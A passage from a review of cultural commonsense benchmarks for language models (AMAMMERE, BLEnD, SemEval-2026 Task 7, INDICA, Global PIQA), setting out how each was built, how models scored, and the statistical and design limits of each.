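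The AMAMMERE paper suggests that Americans agreed more because the content was already centered on the United States. The makeup of the two groups may also have contributed. The American volunteers were mostly White or Asian and came disproportionately from the Northeast. The Ghanaians came mainly from the Akan and Ga-Dangme groups and from Greater Accra, the region around the capital. AMAMMERE's Ghanaian answers are therefore best read as those of young, English-speaking people in and around Accra, and some may not hold in northern Ghana.

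One step in building the options can make the countries look more different than they are. If Ghanaians and Americans gave their highest ratings to similar answers, the researchers moved down the list until they found answers that contrasted. For example, if people in both countries mostly roast their chicken, but the second choice is soup in Ghana and frying in the United States, the finished question could offer soup and frying and leave out roasting. The third-round vote offers some protection, because the Ghanaians saw the American answer next to their own and still had to choose theirs by a wide margin, but it does not help when the shared favourite is missing from the options.

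### What eight models chose

Acquaye and colleagues tested eight models. They trained the two oldest, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on the three source datasets. They tested the other six without any examples. These were chat models released in 2023 and 2024: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

The models first received only the four answers, without the question. This detects clues in the wording, since a model that favours one country's answers at this stage must be reacting to the answers themselves. Llama 3 70B chose Ghanaian and American answers equally often. The table shows how its choices changed once it saw the question.

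| What Llama 3 70B (April 2024) saw | Ghanaian answer | American answer | Either distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four answers alone | 41.8% | 41.6% | 16.6% |
| A question naming no country | 23.4% | 68.6% | 8.0% |
| The Ghanaian version | 60.0% | 33.0% | 7.0% |
| The American version | 18.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% |

All eight models picked the American answer more often than the Ghanaian one when no country was named. Llama 2 7B had the smallest gap, 44% to 37%. RoBERTa-base preferred American answers even without the question, by 35% to 25%, so the control test did not show equal preferences for every model.

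Llama 3 70B favoured the American answer to the unspecified questions, but the reason is less certain. Acquaye and colleagues attribute the preference to the amount of American text on which models train. But the questions also came from American datasets, where a worker had written each one with a particular answer in mind, and the situation they describe remains after names and places are removed. A question about making Christmas feel magical for small children may suit presents and a decorated tree better than food and games, whoever is answering. Testing the model on a matching set of questions written by Ghanaians, with the Ghanaian references then removed, would show how much of the effect comes from the model and how much from the questions.

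It is also debatable whether a model should split its answers evenly. The United States has about ten times as many people as Ghana, so a model that had to guess the nationality of someone writing in English would do well to guess American. By that standard, choosing the Ghanaian answer 23% of the time is high. But guessing American is wrong for every Ghanaian user. It would be more sensible to ask where the person lives or to give both answers, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow either.

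The versions that name a country avoid this problem because they have a correct answer. Naming Ghana raised Llama 3 70B's share of Ghanaian answers from 23% to 60%, but the model scored 77% on the American version. With 175 questions, a 17-point gap is too large to be chance. The other seven models also scored higher on the American version. Acquaye and colleagues write that most models passed 50% once the question gave cultural cues, but this is true only of the American version, where seven of the eight did. On the Ghanaian version, only Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B passed 50%, and Gemma 7B scored exactly 50%.

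Most of Llama 3 70B's errors on the Ghanaian version were American answers. When the researchers removed the American answers and left only the Ghanaian answer and its distractor, the model was right 88% of the time. It could usually tell a sensible Ghanaian answer from an absurd one, but it often chose an American answer over both. For example, the Christmas question asks how Kojo can make Bronya feel more magical for his family, and the Ghanaian answer is to provide enough food, drinks and games. Five of the seven models whose replies the paper prints, including Llama 3 70B, chose the decorated tree and the presents. Kojo and Bronya are the only hints of Ghana in the question, and some of the models evidently did not adjust their answers to them. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B chose the Ghanaian answer, though their explanations contained nothing specific to Ghana.

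Part of the 17-point gap may come from the labels. The Ghanaian volunteers agreed with one another less than the Americans did, so a well-informed Ghanaian would match the Ghanaian labels less often than a well-informed American would match the American ones. The researchers give no human score for either set, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

The results by topic support few conclusions because two thirds of the questions are about social customs and lifestyle, which leaves few for the other topics. On the social customs and lifestyle questions, Llama 3 70B scored 70% on the American version and 52% on the Ghanaian one with the plainest of three prompts. The widest gap was in architecture and housing, at 84% to 42%, but that topic has only 19 questions. The scores were equal in geography, which has nine.

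These scores describe models that were more than two years old by late 2026. Newer models answer questions about Ghana more accurately. On the Ghanaian questions in *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a cultural test for African languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% in English and 69% in Twi, an Akan language. These figures cannot be compared with Llama 3 70B's 60% because the questions are different. They also measure knowledge, and a model that answers questions about a country well can still treat a question that names no country as if it came from somewhere else. AMAMMERE would be easy to rerun because its 525 items are public on Hugging Face, but that also means some newer models may have been trained on them.

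### How many labels would change?

AMAMMERE shows that a commonsense question can have one well-supported answer in the United States and another in Ghana, but it does not estimate how often this happens. Acquaye chose 200 of the roughly 70,000 questions in CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA because she expected Ghanaians to disagree with the recorded answers. The paper does not report how many questions she read to find them. The share of questions whose answers would change might be half if she read 400, or one in a hundred if she read 20,000.

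Her expectations are not a reliable guide to the rate either. Volunteers in the surveys answered rewritten questions and wrote new options for them. No survey asked Ghanaians to answer the original items with their original options, so the study does not measure how many would reject the original labels, even for the 200 items she picked.

A much simpler study could provide an estimate. Researchers could draw 400 items at random from one benchmark, leave them unchanged, and have enough Ghanaians answer each one to identify a clear majority. The share of items on which the majority rejects the gold label would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Some of the rejected labels would be plain errors that Americans would reject too, so an American group would have to answer the same items. The difference between the two groups' rejection rates would be the part due to country.

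### When the country should make no difference

FORK and AMAMMERE test whether a model changes its answer when the country changes. Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps its answer when a fact is the same everywhere. They give the example of a reply stating that ice is denser than water in China. They compared China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States on eight models from 2023. The table shows the results for the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, with all questions in English.

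| Country | Culture-specific questions answered correctly | General facts accepted as true in that country | Chosen as the country where a general fact is most likely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 87% | 59% |
| China | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| India | 81% | 87% | 8% |
| Kenya | 53% | 87% | 12% |
| Iran | 44% | 87% | 1% |

The first column covers questions whose answers vary from country to country, such as which side of a car the driver sits on or what colour a traditional wedding dress is. Random guessing would score about 25%. The questions are the same for every country, so the low scores for Kenya and Iran cannot be due to harder questions. Asking in the local language did not reliably raise scores. GPT-4's score rose from 44% to 51% for Iran when the questions were in Farsi, but fell from 53% to 45% for Kenya in Swahili and from 81% to 70% for India in Hindi. Software translated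 the questions, so poor translation may explain some of the drops.

For the second column, the researchers took 1,000 general statements, such as that water freezes into ice when cooled, and asked whether each was true in a given country. GPT-4's answers barely changed with the country, as they should. Llama 2 7B accepted 43% of the statements when the question named the United States and between 26% and 32% when it named any of the other four countries. The scores are a poor measure of how much a model knows, because every statement was true and a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Falcon-7B came close. Some models lost points through caution. Vicuna-13B, for example, rejected a statement about the metabolism of most parakeets on the grounds that metabolism depends on the species.

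The last column comes from a stranger task, in which models had to choose the one country where a general statement was most likely to be true. Across all the models, the United States came up 6.8 times as often as Kenya. FORK and AMAMMERE found the same default, but here it appeared on questions with no cultural content, and the design exaggerates it. The best reply is that the statement is true in all five countries, but the researchers discarded such replies as invalid. The percentages therefore cover only the cases in which a model chose one country despite the flawed question. Not every model favored the United States, and Falcon-7B chose Iran 71% of the time.

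The tests of general facts point to a gap in AMAMMERE. Acquaye and colleagues treat a model as culturally adaptable if its answers change when the question moves from the United States to Ghana, but they include only questions whose answers should change. A model that changed its answers whenever a question mentioned Ghana, including answers about ice and gravity, could therefore look adaptable. Detecting this would require adding questions that Ghanaians and Americans answer the same way, and the 50 that the researchers discarded may include some.

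## Asking the same questions in many places: BLEnD and INDICA

The Ghana–US test started from questions that American workers had written, and a Ghanaian researcher picked the ones whose answers she expected to differ in Ghana. Other projects write one list of everyday questions, ask people in every place they want to cover, and record the answers from each. "When do people typically have dinner?" then has a separate gold label for each place, and no place's answer is the default. Somebody still has to write the list, though, and recruiting people everywhere is expensive, so each place usually has a very small panel.

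### BLEnD: sixteen places, five people each

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 16 places and 13 languages. Thirteen of the places are countries, including the United States, Mexico, Greece, Iran, Ethiopia and both Koreas, and the other three are Assam in India, northern Nigeria, and West Java in Indonesia. Native speakers wrote 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure, leaving a blank for the name of the place. They had to avoid purely factual questions and questions that invite a stereotype, such as who does the housework. The questions are in English for the United States and Britain, and in both English and a local language for every other place, which makes 15,000 in all.

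Five people in each place answered every question in their own words. On average, 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer, so on a typical question most people agreed but at least one gave a different answer. Social IQa would have kept only the majority's choice. Myung and colleagues kept every answer and counted a model's short answer as correct if it matched any of them, so a question with five different answers has five correct ones.

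Even with this generous rule, accuracy varied widely between places. The average across all the models tested was 79.22% for the United States and 12.18% for Ethiopia when the questions were in Amharic. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a gap of 57.34 points between its best and worst places. Models did better in the local language than in English for places with widely written languages, but better in English for places whose languages have little text online.

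Such a gap could mean that a model doesn't know how Ethiopians live, that it reads Amharic poorly, or that the scoring program fails to recognise a correct Amharic answer. A later test partly separates these causes.

### SemEval-2026 Task 7

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams submit systems for language tasks set by organisers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs, adding Morocco, Bulgaria, Ireland, the Basque Country, Sri Lanka and Japan, among others. For each new pair, a native speaker recruited five people who had spent at least half their lives in that place.

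The organisers translated the existing questions for the new places, or swapped in the name of the new country, instead of writing new ones. A Bulgarian could therefore be asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival, and could reply that the question did not apply. None of the questions came from Bulgarians, so the test can show how Bulgarians answer other people's questions but can show little about customs that nobody else would ask about.

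Teams could enter systems for short answers, multiple choice, or both. The multiple-choice version is in English. Its four options are answers from different places, and the gold label is the one most people in the named place gave. The distractors are what people do somewhere else, unlike the asanka and the wishing well in the Ghana–US test.

On the new places, the best short-answer system averaged 59.5%. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and looked up documents about each region before answering. The organisers' baseline, GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) with a plain instruction, matched that average. The best multiple-choice system, in which several copies of GPT-5-mini debated the questions they were likely to get wrong, averaged 94.8%, about two points above the 92.7% for GPT-4.1 alone.

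The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in six of the new places.

| Place | Short answers in the local language | Short answers in English | Multiple choice in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
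| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |

The last column is so much higher because a model can find the Moroccan answer by ruling out the three that come from other places. To get a short answer right, it has to state what Moroccans do in words that one of five Moroccans also used.

Language clearly affects scores, which were 19 points higher in English than in Irish on questions about the same country. The country also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% on Tamil questions about Singapore and 38.6% on Tamil questions about Sri Lanka.

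Word matching lowers scores more in some languages than in others. The program compared the exact wording of answers after trimming grammatical endings, and rejected answers that only had a similar meaning. The organisers chose this method because a croissant and a cake are similar in meaning but are different breakfasts. One team had people check its Persian answers by hand, and they rated the system 18 points higher than the program had. If other languages with many word endings lose as many points, some of the gaps in short-answer scores come from the scoring method.

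On the original questions, GPT-4.1 scored 80.2% for the United States and 35.4% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Asking about Ethiopia in English raised its score only to 42.2%, so Amharic grammar cannot account for 38 points of the 45-point gap. In multiple choice, where the model only has to pick a letter, it scored 95.2% for the United States and 77.2% for Ethiopia. The remaining 18-point gap is good evidence that the model knows less about everyday life in Ethiopia. Retrieval did not always close such gaps. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports that a smaller model was still weak on Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese when given retrieved documents.

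The organisers based their main results on the new places because the old answers had been public since 2024. On the original places, the winning short-answer system scored between 93.6% and 100%, including 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the published data. It is at least as likely that this system found copies of BLEnD's answers in the collection of documents it drew on. Finding them in either language could explain why its scores in English and in the local language never differed by more than 0.6 points, although models usually recall facts much less reliably in Amharic than in English. Either way, a score near 100% on the old questions does not show how well a system knows Ethiopia.

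Another team, Pinetree, which came third in multiple choice with 93.1%, told its models to prefer "nationally salient norms when regional variation exists". This makes sense for a test with one gold label per country, but it would serve users badly in regions where people do something else.

### INDICA: one list for five parts of India

Madhusudan and colleagues published INDICA in January 2026 to measure how much everyday knowledge varies within one country. They divided India, which has 28 states and 22 official languages, into North, South, East, West and Central regions.

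The researchers took their subjects from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue in which anthropologists sort cultural knowledge into more than 700 subcategories. They picked 18 of these, in eight domains such as food, finance, festivals and traffic. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) proposed eight to ten topics for each subcategory, and the researchers kept 39 in total. They wrote three to eight sample questions per topic by hand and had GPT-4 write more in the same style. Removing vague and repetitive questions left 611.

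Some questions on the list make regions likely to give different answers. Every question began with "In your region", and some of the sample questions asked for local peculiarities, such as the most unique form of transport "that may not be found in other regions". Two regions are unlikely to agree on this if both answer accurately. The law settles the answer to other questions, such as whether drivers may tint their car windows. Any overall rate of agreement therefore depends on the mix of questions.

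The researchers recruited five people per region through Prolific, all of whom had lived there for more than half their lives. Each of the 25 answered all 611 questions in October and November 2025, spread over 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or about 14 to 46 hours per person.

A region got a gold label for a question if at least four of its five people gave answers with the same meaning. Otherwise the researchers recorded "N/A". GPT-4o made each provisional judgement and two of the researchers checked it. They always agreed with each other, which is unusual over thousands of judgements, and both could see GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own. The researchers kept the 515 questions on which at least one region reached agreement, which have 1,630 gold labels in total, ranging from 276 in the East to 354 in the West.

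Because the same five people answered every question for a region, one unusual person could greatly reduce the region's number of labels. The East's low total may mean that eastern India is more varied, as the researchers suggest, or that one of its five participants followed a different religion from the other four. The researchers did not break the answers down by religion, caste or urban and rural residence, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

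The South's gold labels include Pongal as a time for shop discounts and Jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a bull, as a harvest festival game. Both belong mainly to Tamil Nadu, whereas Kerala's harvest festival is Onam. At least four of the five southern participants must have named each, so "South India" in this dataset may largely mean Tamil Nadu.

### What the 39.4% counts

Madhusudan and colleagues lead with the finding that all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of questions, and they conclude that cultural commonsense in India is predominantly regional. That percentage is 52 of the 132 questions for which every region had a gold label. The other 383 questions could not be compared across all five regions because at least one region's panel did not reach four-out-of-five agreement.

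The paper also gives rates for each of the eight domains, from 1.8% for festivals and rituals to 22.6% for traffic and transport. These are all far below 39.4% because they are calculated over all the questions in the domain. In traffic, for example, 12 of 53 questions had the same answer everywhere. Calculated the same way, the overall rate is 52 out of 515, or 10.1%.

The 10.1% figure comes from counting a question as not shared whenever any panel of five was divided, even if the regions would have agreed with larger panels. The 39.4% figure leaves out those questions, which make up three quarters of the dataset. Neither figure therefore measures the share of everyday customs that Indians have in common. The counts show only that, of the remaining questions, 52 had the same answer everywhere and 80 did not.

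### What a panel of five can detect

Panels of five miss many customs that most people share. If a share p of a region follows a practice, and the five participants are a random sample, the chance that at least four of them report it is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.8, the chance that a practice reaches at least four out of five in one region is 0.410 + 0.328, or 74%. The chance that it does so in all five regions is 0.737 to the fifth power, or 22%.

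| Share of every region that follows the practice | One region's panel reaches four out of five | All five panels do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.7% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 65.4% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 21.8% |
| 70% | 52.8% | 4.1% |

Few customs are more widely shared than one that four in five people follow everywhere in India, yet this method would fail to record such a custom as national 78% of the time. The researchers told GPT-4 to propose topics on which at least 70% of a group agree. When exactly 70% agree, at least four members of a five-person panel will agree about 53% of the time. The five regions reached that level of agreement on an average of 326 of the 611 questions, which is also 53%.

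Support evidently varied from question to question, though. If it had been 70% for every question, all five panels would have reached agreement on only about 25, but they did so on 132. Some questions must have had near-unanimous answers in every region, while others divided people everywhere.

The opposite mistake, in which a panel settles on a minority practice, is much rarer. If 80% of a region does one thing and 20% another, the chance that at least four of the five participants report the second is less than 1%. Still, chance alone could have produced some of the 80 questions on which all five regions had a gold label but the labels were not all the same. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that people split between them in the same proportion all over India. Even with the split that produces the most false differences, roughly 72 to 28, all five panels would reach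 agreement but not all on the same answer for about 1.4% of questions, or eight of the 611.

So most of the 80 differences are not due to chance in sampling, provided the participants are reasonably typical of their regions. But small panels do undermine any claim about the remaining 383 questions, and therefore the claim that most everyday knowledge in India is regional.

### How strict matching adds disagreement

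INDICA's method of comparing answers also raised the number of differences. It counted two regions as agreeing only if their gold labels described exactly the same practice. When asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, the North, West and Central regions answered silk and the South answered silk and cotton. INDICA counted the South as disagreeing with the other three, even though all four named silk.

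Another of the paper's examples has the same weakness. For the most common gift to new parents, the gold label is jewelry in the North, bangles (a kind of jewelry) in the South, jewelry and sweets in Central India, and clothes in both the East and West. The regions do differ on this question, but they form two or three groups instead of the four that strict matching produces.

An appendix shows how much the rule for agreement matters. GPT-4o counted two regions as agreeing if any part of their answers matched, which gave 75 of 106 questions (71%) the same answer in all five regions. The human reviewers removed 26 of these and added none, leaving 49 (46%). In comparisons of two regions at a time, they removed 634 agreements and added two. The appendix's totals do not match the 132 and 52 in the main text, so the proportions are more useful than the counts.

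The looser standard is also flawed, because two regions that each name three festivals can match on only the least important one. Even so, about 39 of the 132 questions have no answer element common to all five regions, and chance could explain only about eight of these. In one clear case, people in the East said shops offer discounts at Durga Puja, while the other regions all named Diwali. In another, people named Jallikattu as a harvest festival game in the South and kite flying in Central India. INDICA therefore gives good evidence that dozens of ordinary questions have no single Indian answer, and a benchmark with one gold label for India would mark some Indians wrong on each of them.

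The evidence about which regions resemble each other is weaker. North and Central India agreed most often, on 68.3% of the questions for which both had labels. South and East India agreed least often, on 60.1%. With about 220 questions per pair, a gap of eight points between the highest and lowest of ten pairs could easily be due to chance.

INDICA most needs a second panel from the same region. If two panels of northerners matched on 95% of questions under the same strict rule, the rates of 60% to 68% between regions would show a large regional effect. If they matched on 70%, most of the apparent regional difference would be ordinary variation between any two groups of five people. Five more participants in one region would be enough for a rough answer.

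The participants' backgrounds probably have the opposite effect. Prolific reaches Indians who are comfortable in English and online, and their lives may be more alike than those of villagers. A sample with more rural people could well show larger differences both between and within regions.

### How eight models did on India's regions

Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. Each question named a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and asked for an answer in one sentence. Each model answered all 1,630 questions 30 times. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared the answers with the gold labels. On a sample of 200 answers, it matched human checkers 87% to 88% of the time.

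| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

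The researchers report the first column as the models' accuracy, 13.4% to 20.9%, and infer that models lack region-specific knowledge. But the judging model's instructions make "fully correct" very hard to achieve. The judge had to mark an answer as only partly correct if it contained anything beyond the gold label, even something true. For one question, the gold label was that pupils stay in their classroom while teachers move. A model that said this, and added that some secondary schools have pupils move for specialised subjects, got half marks.

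In a sample of 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct answers, 89 had the core of the gold label plus something extra. If that sample is typical, about 81% of the model's answers contained the expected one. Some of the additions were wrong, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy either, but it is far higher than 14.1%. The ranking also depends on whether partly correct answers count. Qwen3-VL had the most fully correct answers and also the most incorrect ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest of both. The first column mostly shows which models kept their answers short.

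The share of incorrect answers, 10.6% to 17.8%, is a better guide to what the models did not know, but it would be easier to interpret alongside a human score. The researchers already had the 25 participants' answers and could have had the judging model grade each one against the region's gold label. People who mentioned two gifts where the label has one would also have lost marks.

Accuracy on fully correct answers differed by only three to five points between INDICA's best and worst regions, compared with tens of points between the best and worst places in BLEnD. One reason may be that INDICA's questions and answers were all in English.

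### Which region stands for India

A second test left out the region's name and told the models only that each question was about Indian culture. It used the 79 questions on which the regions had given at least three different answers, and offered those answers as options. A model that gave each option an equal chance would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models chose the answers from Central India (24.7% to 28.8% of the time) and the North (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that. Most models chose the West's and East's answers less often, around 13% to 19% of the time.

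In earlier tests, models had shown the same kind of default between countries, for example by favouring American answers over Ghanaian ones. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) found in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* that models with no clue about a user's background mostly declined to name a country, but when they did name one, it was most often the United States.

Madhusudan and colleagues offer three explanations for the Indian pattern: Hindi, spoken mainly in the North and Central regions, dominates Indian-language text on the web; models split words from smaller languages into less meaningful pieces; and Bollywood spreads northern customs. All three are plausible, but the researchers tested none of them. The first two also apply only indirectly, because the questions and answer options were in English.

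Another possible cause is that sensible guesses would favour some regions over others. The five regions have different populations, and an answer shared by several regions is a better guess about an Indian whose region isn't given than one found in a single region. Central India agreed with the North and the West more than almost any other pair did, so its answers are often the shared ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the West also often agreed with its neighbours, yet the models chose its answers too rarely.

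The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Madhusudan and colleagues report that every model's choices differ from an even spread (p < 0.001), using a chi-squared test on 2,370 choices per model. But those choices are 30 repetitions of the same 79 questions, and a model that picks the northern answer to one question all 30 times has shown only one preference. If every repetition gave the same answer, the correct statistic would be a thirtieth of the reported one. For Qwen3-VL, the model with the strongest result, it would fall from 209 to 7.0, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The models' answers varied somewhat between runs, so the correct value lies between the two.

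All eight models lean the same way, which adds some support, but less than eight independent tests would, because the models answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text. A preference for the North and Central regions is likely, but 79 questions are too few to show how strong it is or whether it would hold for other customs.

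## Native speakers writing their own questions: Global PIQA

INDICA and the extended BLEnD asked people in each place to answer questions that others had written. Most non-English benchmarks give local people even less say because they are translations of English ones.

Translating a question changes its language but not the situation it describes. A perfect translation of PIQA's item about filling a hard-shelled taco into Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, would still ask about a taco, with "into" as the gold label. Translating all of PIQA would produce thousands of Yoruba questions but none about a dish that only Yoruba cooks make, unless an English-speaking worker had happened to write one. Replacing the taco with a Yoruba dish would improve the item, but an English speaker would still have chosen the problem the cook has to solve.

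Some benchmark makers now collect questions in each language from the start. *MSQA* (2026) does this for factual questions. Its 1,064 questions come from 11 language groups, and each has one answer that local sources confirm. Such answers are easy to check, but the method limits a test to what people have written down, and they seldom write down common sense.

### A hundred questions for a co-authorship

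In *Global PIQA*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to write everyday questions in their own languages. The organisers announced the project in June 2025, gave contributors until mid-September, and expanded the test in 2026. More than 350 people from over 65 countries contributed, most of them researchers in language technology. They worked in 146 groups and were offered co-authorship of the paper rather than pay. The organisers recruited them through research mailing lists, social media, personal contacts and groups such as Masakhane, a network for African language technology.

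Each item has a prompt and two solutions, one of them correct, as in the original PIQA. The organisers asked for at least 100 items per language. An average native speaker had to be likely to know the right answer, and the two solutions had to be as similar as possible. The organisers also encouraged questions about local food, places, objects, customs, religion and folklore. They first wanted only physical common sense, but widened the definition because many groups sent questions about social life and general knowledge.

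In 128 of the 146 groups, people drafted every item by hand. One group adapted sentences that family and friends had said in Lima, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. An Estonian group took ideas from random words in an online dictionary. Sixteen groups used a language model to write first drafts, and the two that reported how many they kept had kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

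Chang and colleagues argue that researchers write better questions than paid annotators because they have more expertise and motivation. The checks give this some support. At least one native speaker approved every item, and in the few languages where someone answered the questions without seeing the gold labels, that person nearly always agreed with them. But the organisers still found two datasets in which many labels were reversed. In a later review, contributors changed 7.3% of the items in the original language, and replaced another 22 in Malayalam because they made no sense. They completed that review for 126 of the 136 language varieties. At the same rate, about 73 of the 1,000 items in the other ten would still need changes.

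Not every group started from its own language. The English set was selected from the original PIQA. For about a third of the Japanese items, ChatGPT translated and adapted PIQA questions, and native speakers then checked them. A group in India adapted questions mainly from English and Hindi textbooks for competitive exams and translated them into 12 languages. It was the only contributor for four of those languages (Punjabi, Bhojpuri, Dhundhari and Nagamese). The Haryanvi, Shekhawati and Braj sets are also translations of its questions. Chang and colleagues say that this part of the benchmark involves "very little or no translation", which is true of most of the languages but not of these.

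### Which items count as cultural

Chang and colleagues call an item culture-specific if it meets at least one of three criteria:

- It uses words that do not translate well into English, such as the name of a dish or a local brand.
- It describes a particular holiday, tradition, piece of folklore or saying.
- Its correct answer probably varies by region, as traffic rules and social norms do.

Global PIQA also accepted any item that its writers had marked as cultural. City names did not count, nor did foods with common English names, such as rice and beans, because counting those foods would mean relying on stereotypes about who eats what.

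One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, applied the criteria to machine translations of the submitted items and removed about 2,000 items, mostly because they were too easy or did not test common sense. Of the 29,100 that remained, 40.8% counted as culture-specific.

The official set has 100 items per language, or 13,600 in all. To choose them, the organisers dropped near-duplicates and items whose two solutions differed a lot in length, provided at least 100 items were left in that language. They then took culture-specific items first, and within each group preferred those written without a language model. This raised the culture-specific share to 59.9%.

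That figure reflects the sampling as well as the questions. The official Hindi and Yoruba sets were each chosen from about 1,400 items, so they could be 100% culture-specific. Croatian had only 100 items, so all of them were used, and 8% are culture-specific. These percentages differ mainly because of how many people sent in questions, so they are not evidence that Croatian life has few customs of its own.

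The English-speaking reader may also have missed some culture-specific items. The Sundanese contributors, from Indonesia, say their set covers local foods, customs, music and traditions, yet only 6% of its items count as culture-specific. A Bulgarian group described its questions as "interwoven with Bulgarian cultural elements", but the Bulgarian share is 12%. The writers may have overestimated how local their questions were, but a reader working in English will notice an untranslatable word more easily than a local assumption that looks universal, such as when customers pay for a meal.

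The culture-specific label can also be too broad. Chang and colleagues note that many items with this label mention a local dish or tradition but can be answered without knowing anything about it. The proportion that requires local knowledge is therefore probably below 59.9%, though nobody has measured it.

In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three professional annotators, all native speakers, labeled each of 500 items in five languages. They judged whether the item was culturally sensitive and, separately, what kind of knowledge it required. The first label had only two choices, so three votes always produced a majority. The second had four choices, and 477 items received a majority. Labeling the whole official set of Global PIQA this way would take 40,800 ratings for each of the two labels.

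### What broke in translation

Each language group wrote its own questions, so a score of 95% in Polish and 72% in Lingala could mean that a model is worse at Lingala or that the Lingala questions are harder. Chang and colleagues therefore supplemented these non-parallel questions with a parallel set, the same questions translated into every language.

Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions, each with four options, on topics such as the properties of objects, the order of events and simple counting. They tried to make the questions "culturally agnostic" by leaving out local dishes and customs. Google's Gemini models translated the questions into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the results. The organisers had the models translate each question and each option separately, because a model given them together sometimes replaced a wrong option with a right one.

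Several questions with no obvious cultural content still failed. One depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, but at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped it from every language, along with five others that were ambiguous in English or became so in translation, which left 103 questions.

Urhobo, a language of southern Nigeria, has colour words only for red, white and black, so the translator adapted loan words for questions about blue and yellow. Ekpeye, also from southern Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east and west, so the organisers dropped two questions about directions for that language only.

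These repairs change what the test measures. An Urhobo question that uses a loan word for blue partly tests whether the model recognises the loan word. Each time the organisers drop a question from every language, the remaining set moves towards distinctions that English shares with all the other languages. Any question in the parallel set that depends on a distinction Urhobo makes and English lacks would be there by accident, because English speakers wrote the originals.

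Native speakers corrected about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo, so they must have rewritten much of the text in those three. Gemini could barely write these languages, and the models that Chang and colleagues tested later could barely answer questions in them.

### Removing culture or adding more

The two sets take opposite approaches to correcting a benchmark that reflects one culture. The parallel set removes cultural content so that every language gets the same test and a lower score suggests that the model is weaker in that language. But a model could score 100% on it in Malagasy without knowing anything about life in Madagascar. A perfect score would also reveal little about the assumptions that the two English-speaking writers made without noticing.

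The non-parallel set adds cultural content from as many places as possible. A Korean question can be about military service, and a Dutch one about chocolate sprinkles on bread. This tests knowledge that no translated benchmark would contain, but the questions differ between languages, so scores are harder to compare. Groups also differed in how hard they made their questions. Unlike most groups, the Estonian group that used the dictionary tried its items on six language models and rewrote or dropped those that all six got right.

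BLEnD avoids part of this dilemma by using a single list of questions for every place. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead uses local questions for 14 languages and asks models each one in both the original language and English. Native speakers rated the translations from 1 to 3, and the researchers discarded every item that scored below 3. The questions most closely tied to local life are probably the hardest to translate, so this step likely removed some of the most useful ones. However, few translations scored 1, which suggests that the loss was modest.

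### What the models scored

Chang and colleagues tested 146 models. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models from 2026, available only as a service. Some closed models averaged above 90% on both sets.

Fifteen people answered Global PIQA's non-parallel questions in 12 language varieties and averaged 95.1%; the lowest score was 91%. The groups that chose to run this check may have written better questions than the others. Still, the best models were close to human accuracy in most languages, and at least one model reached 90% on all but 12 of the 136 non-parallel sets.

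Models that anyone can download did worse. The best of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B (April 2026), averaged 82.4% on the parallel set and 84.9% on the non-parallel one. On the parallel set it scored 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for those of Sub-Saharan Africa, a gap of about 28 points. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives the same model's result on MMMLU, a set of exam questions translated from English, as a single average of 85.2%, which can hide a regional gap of that size.

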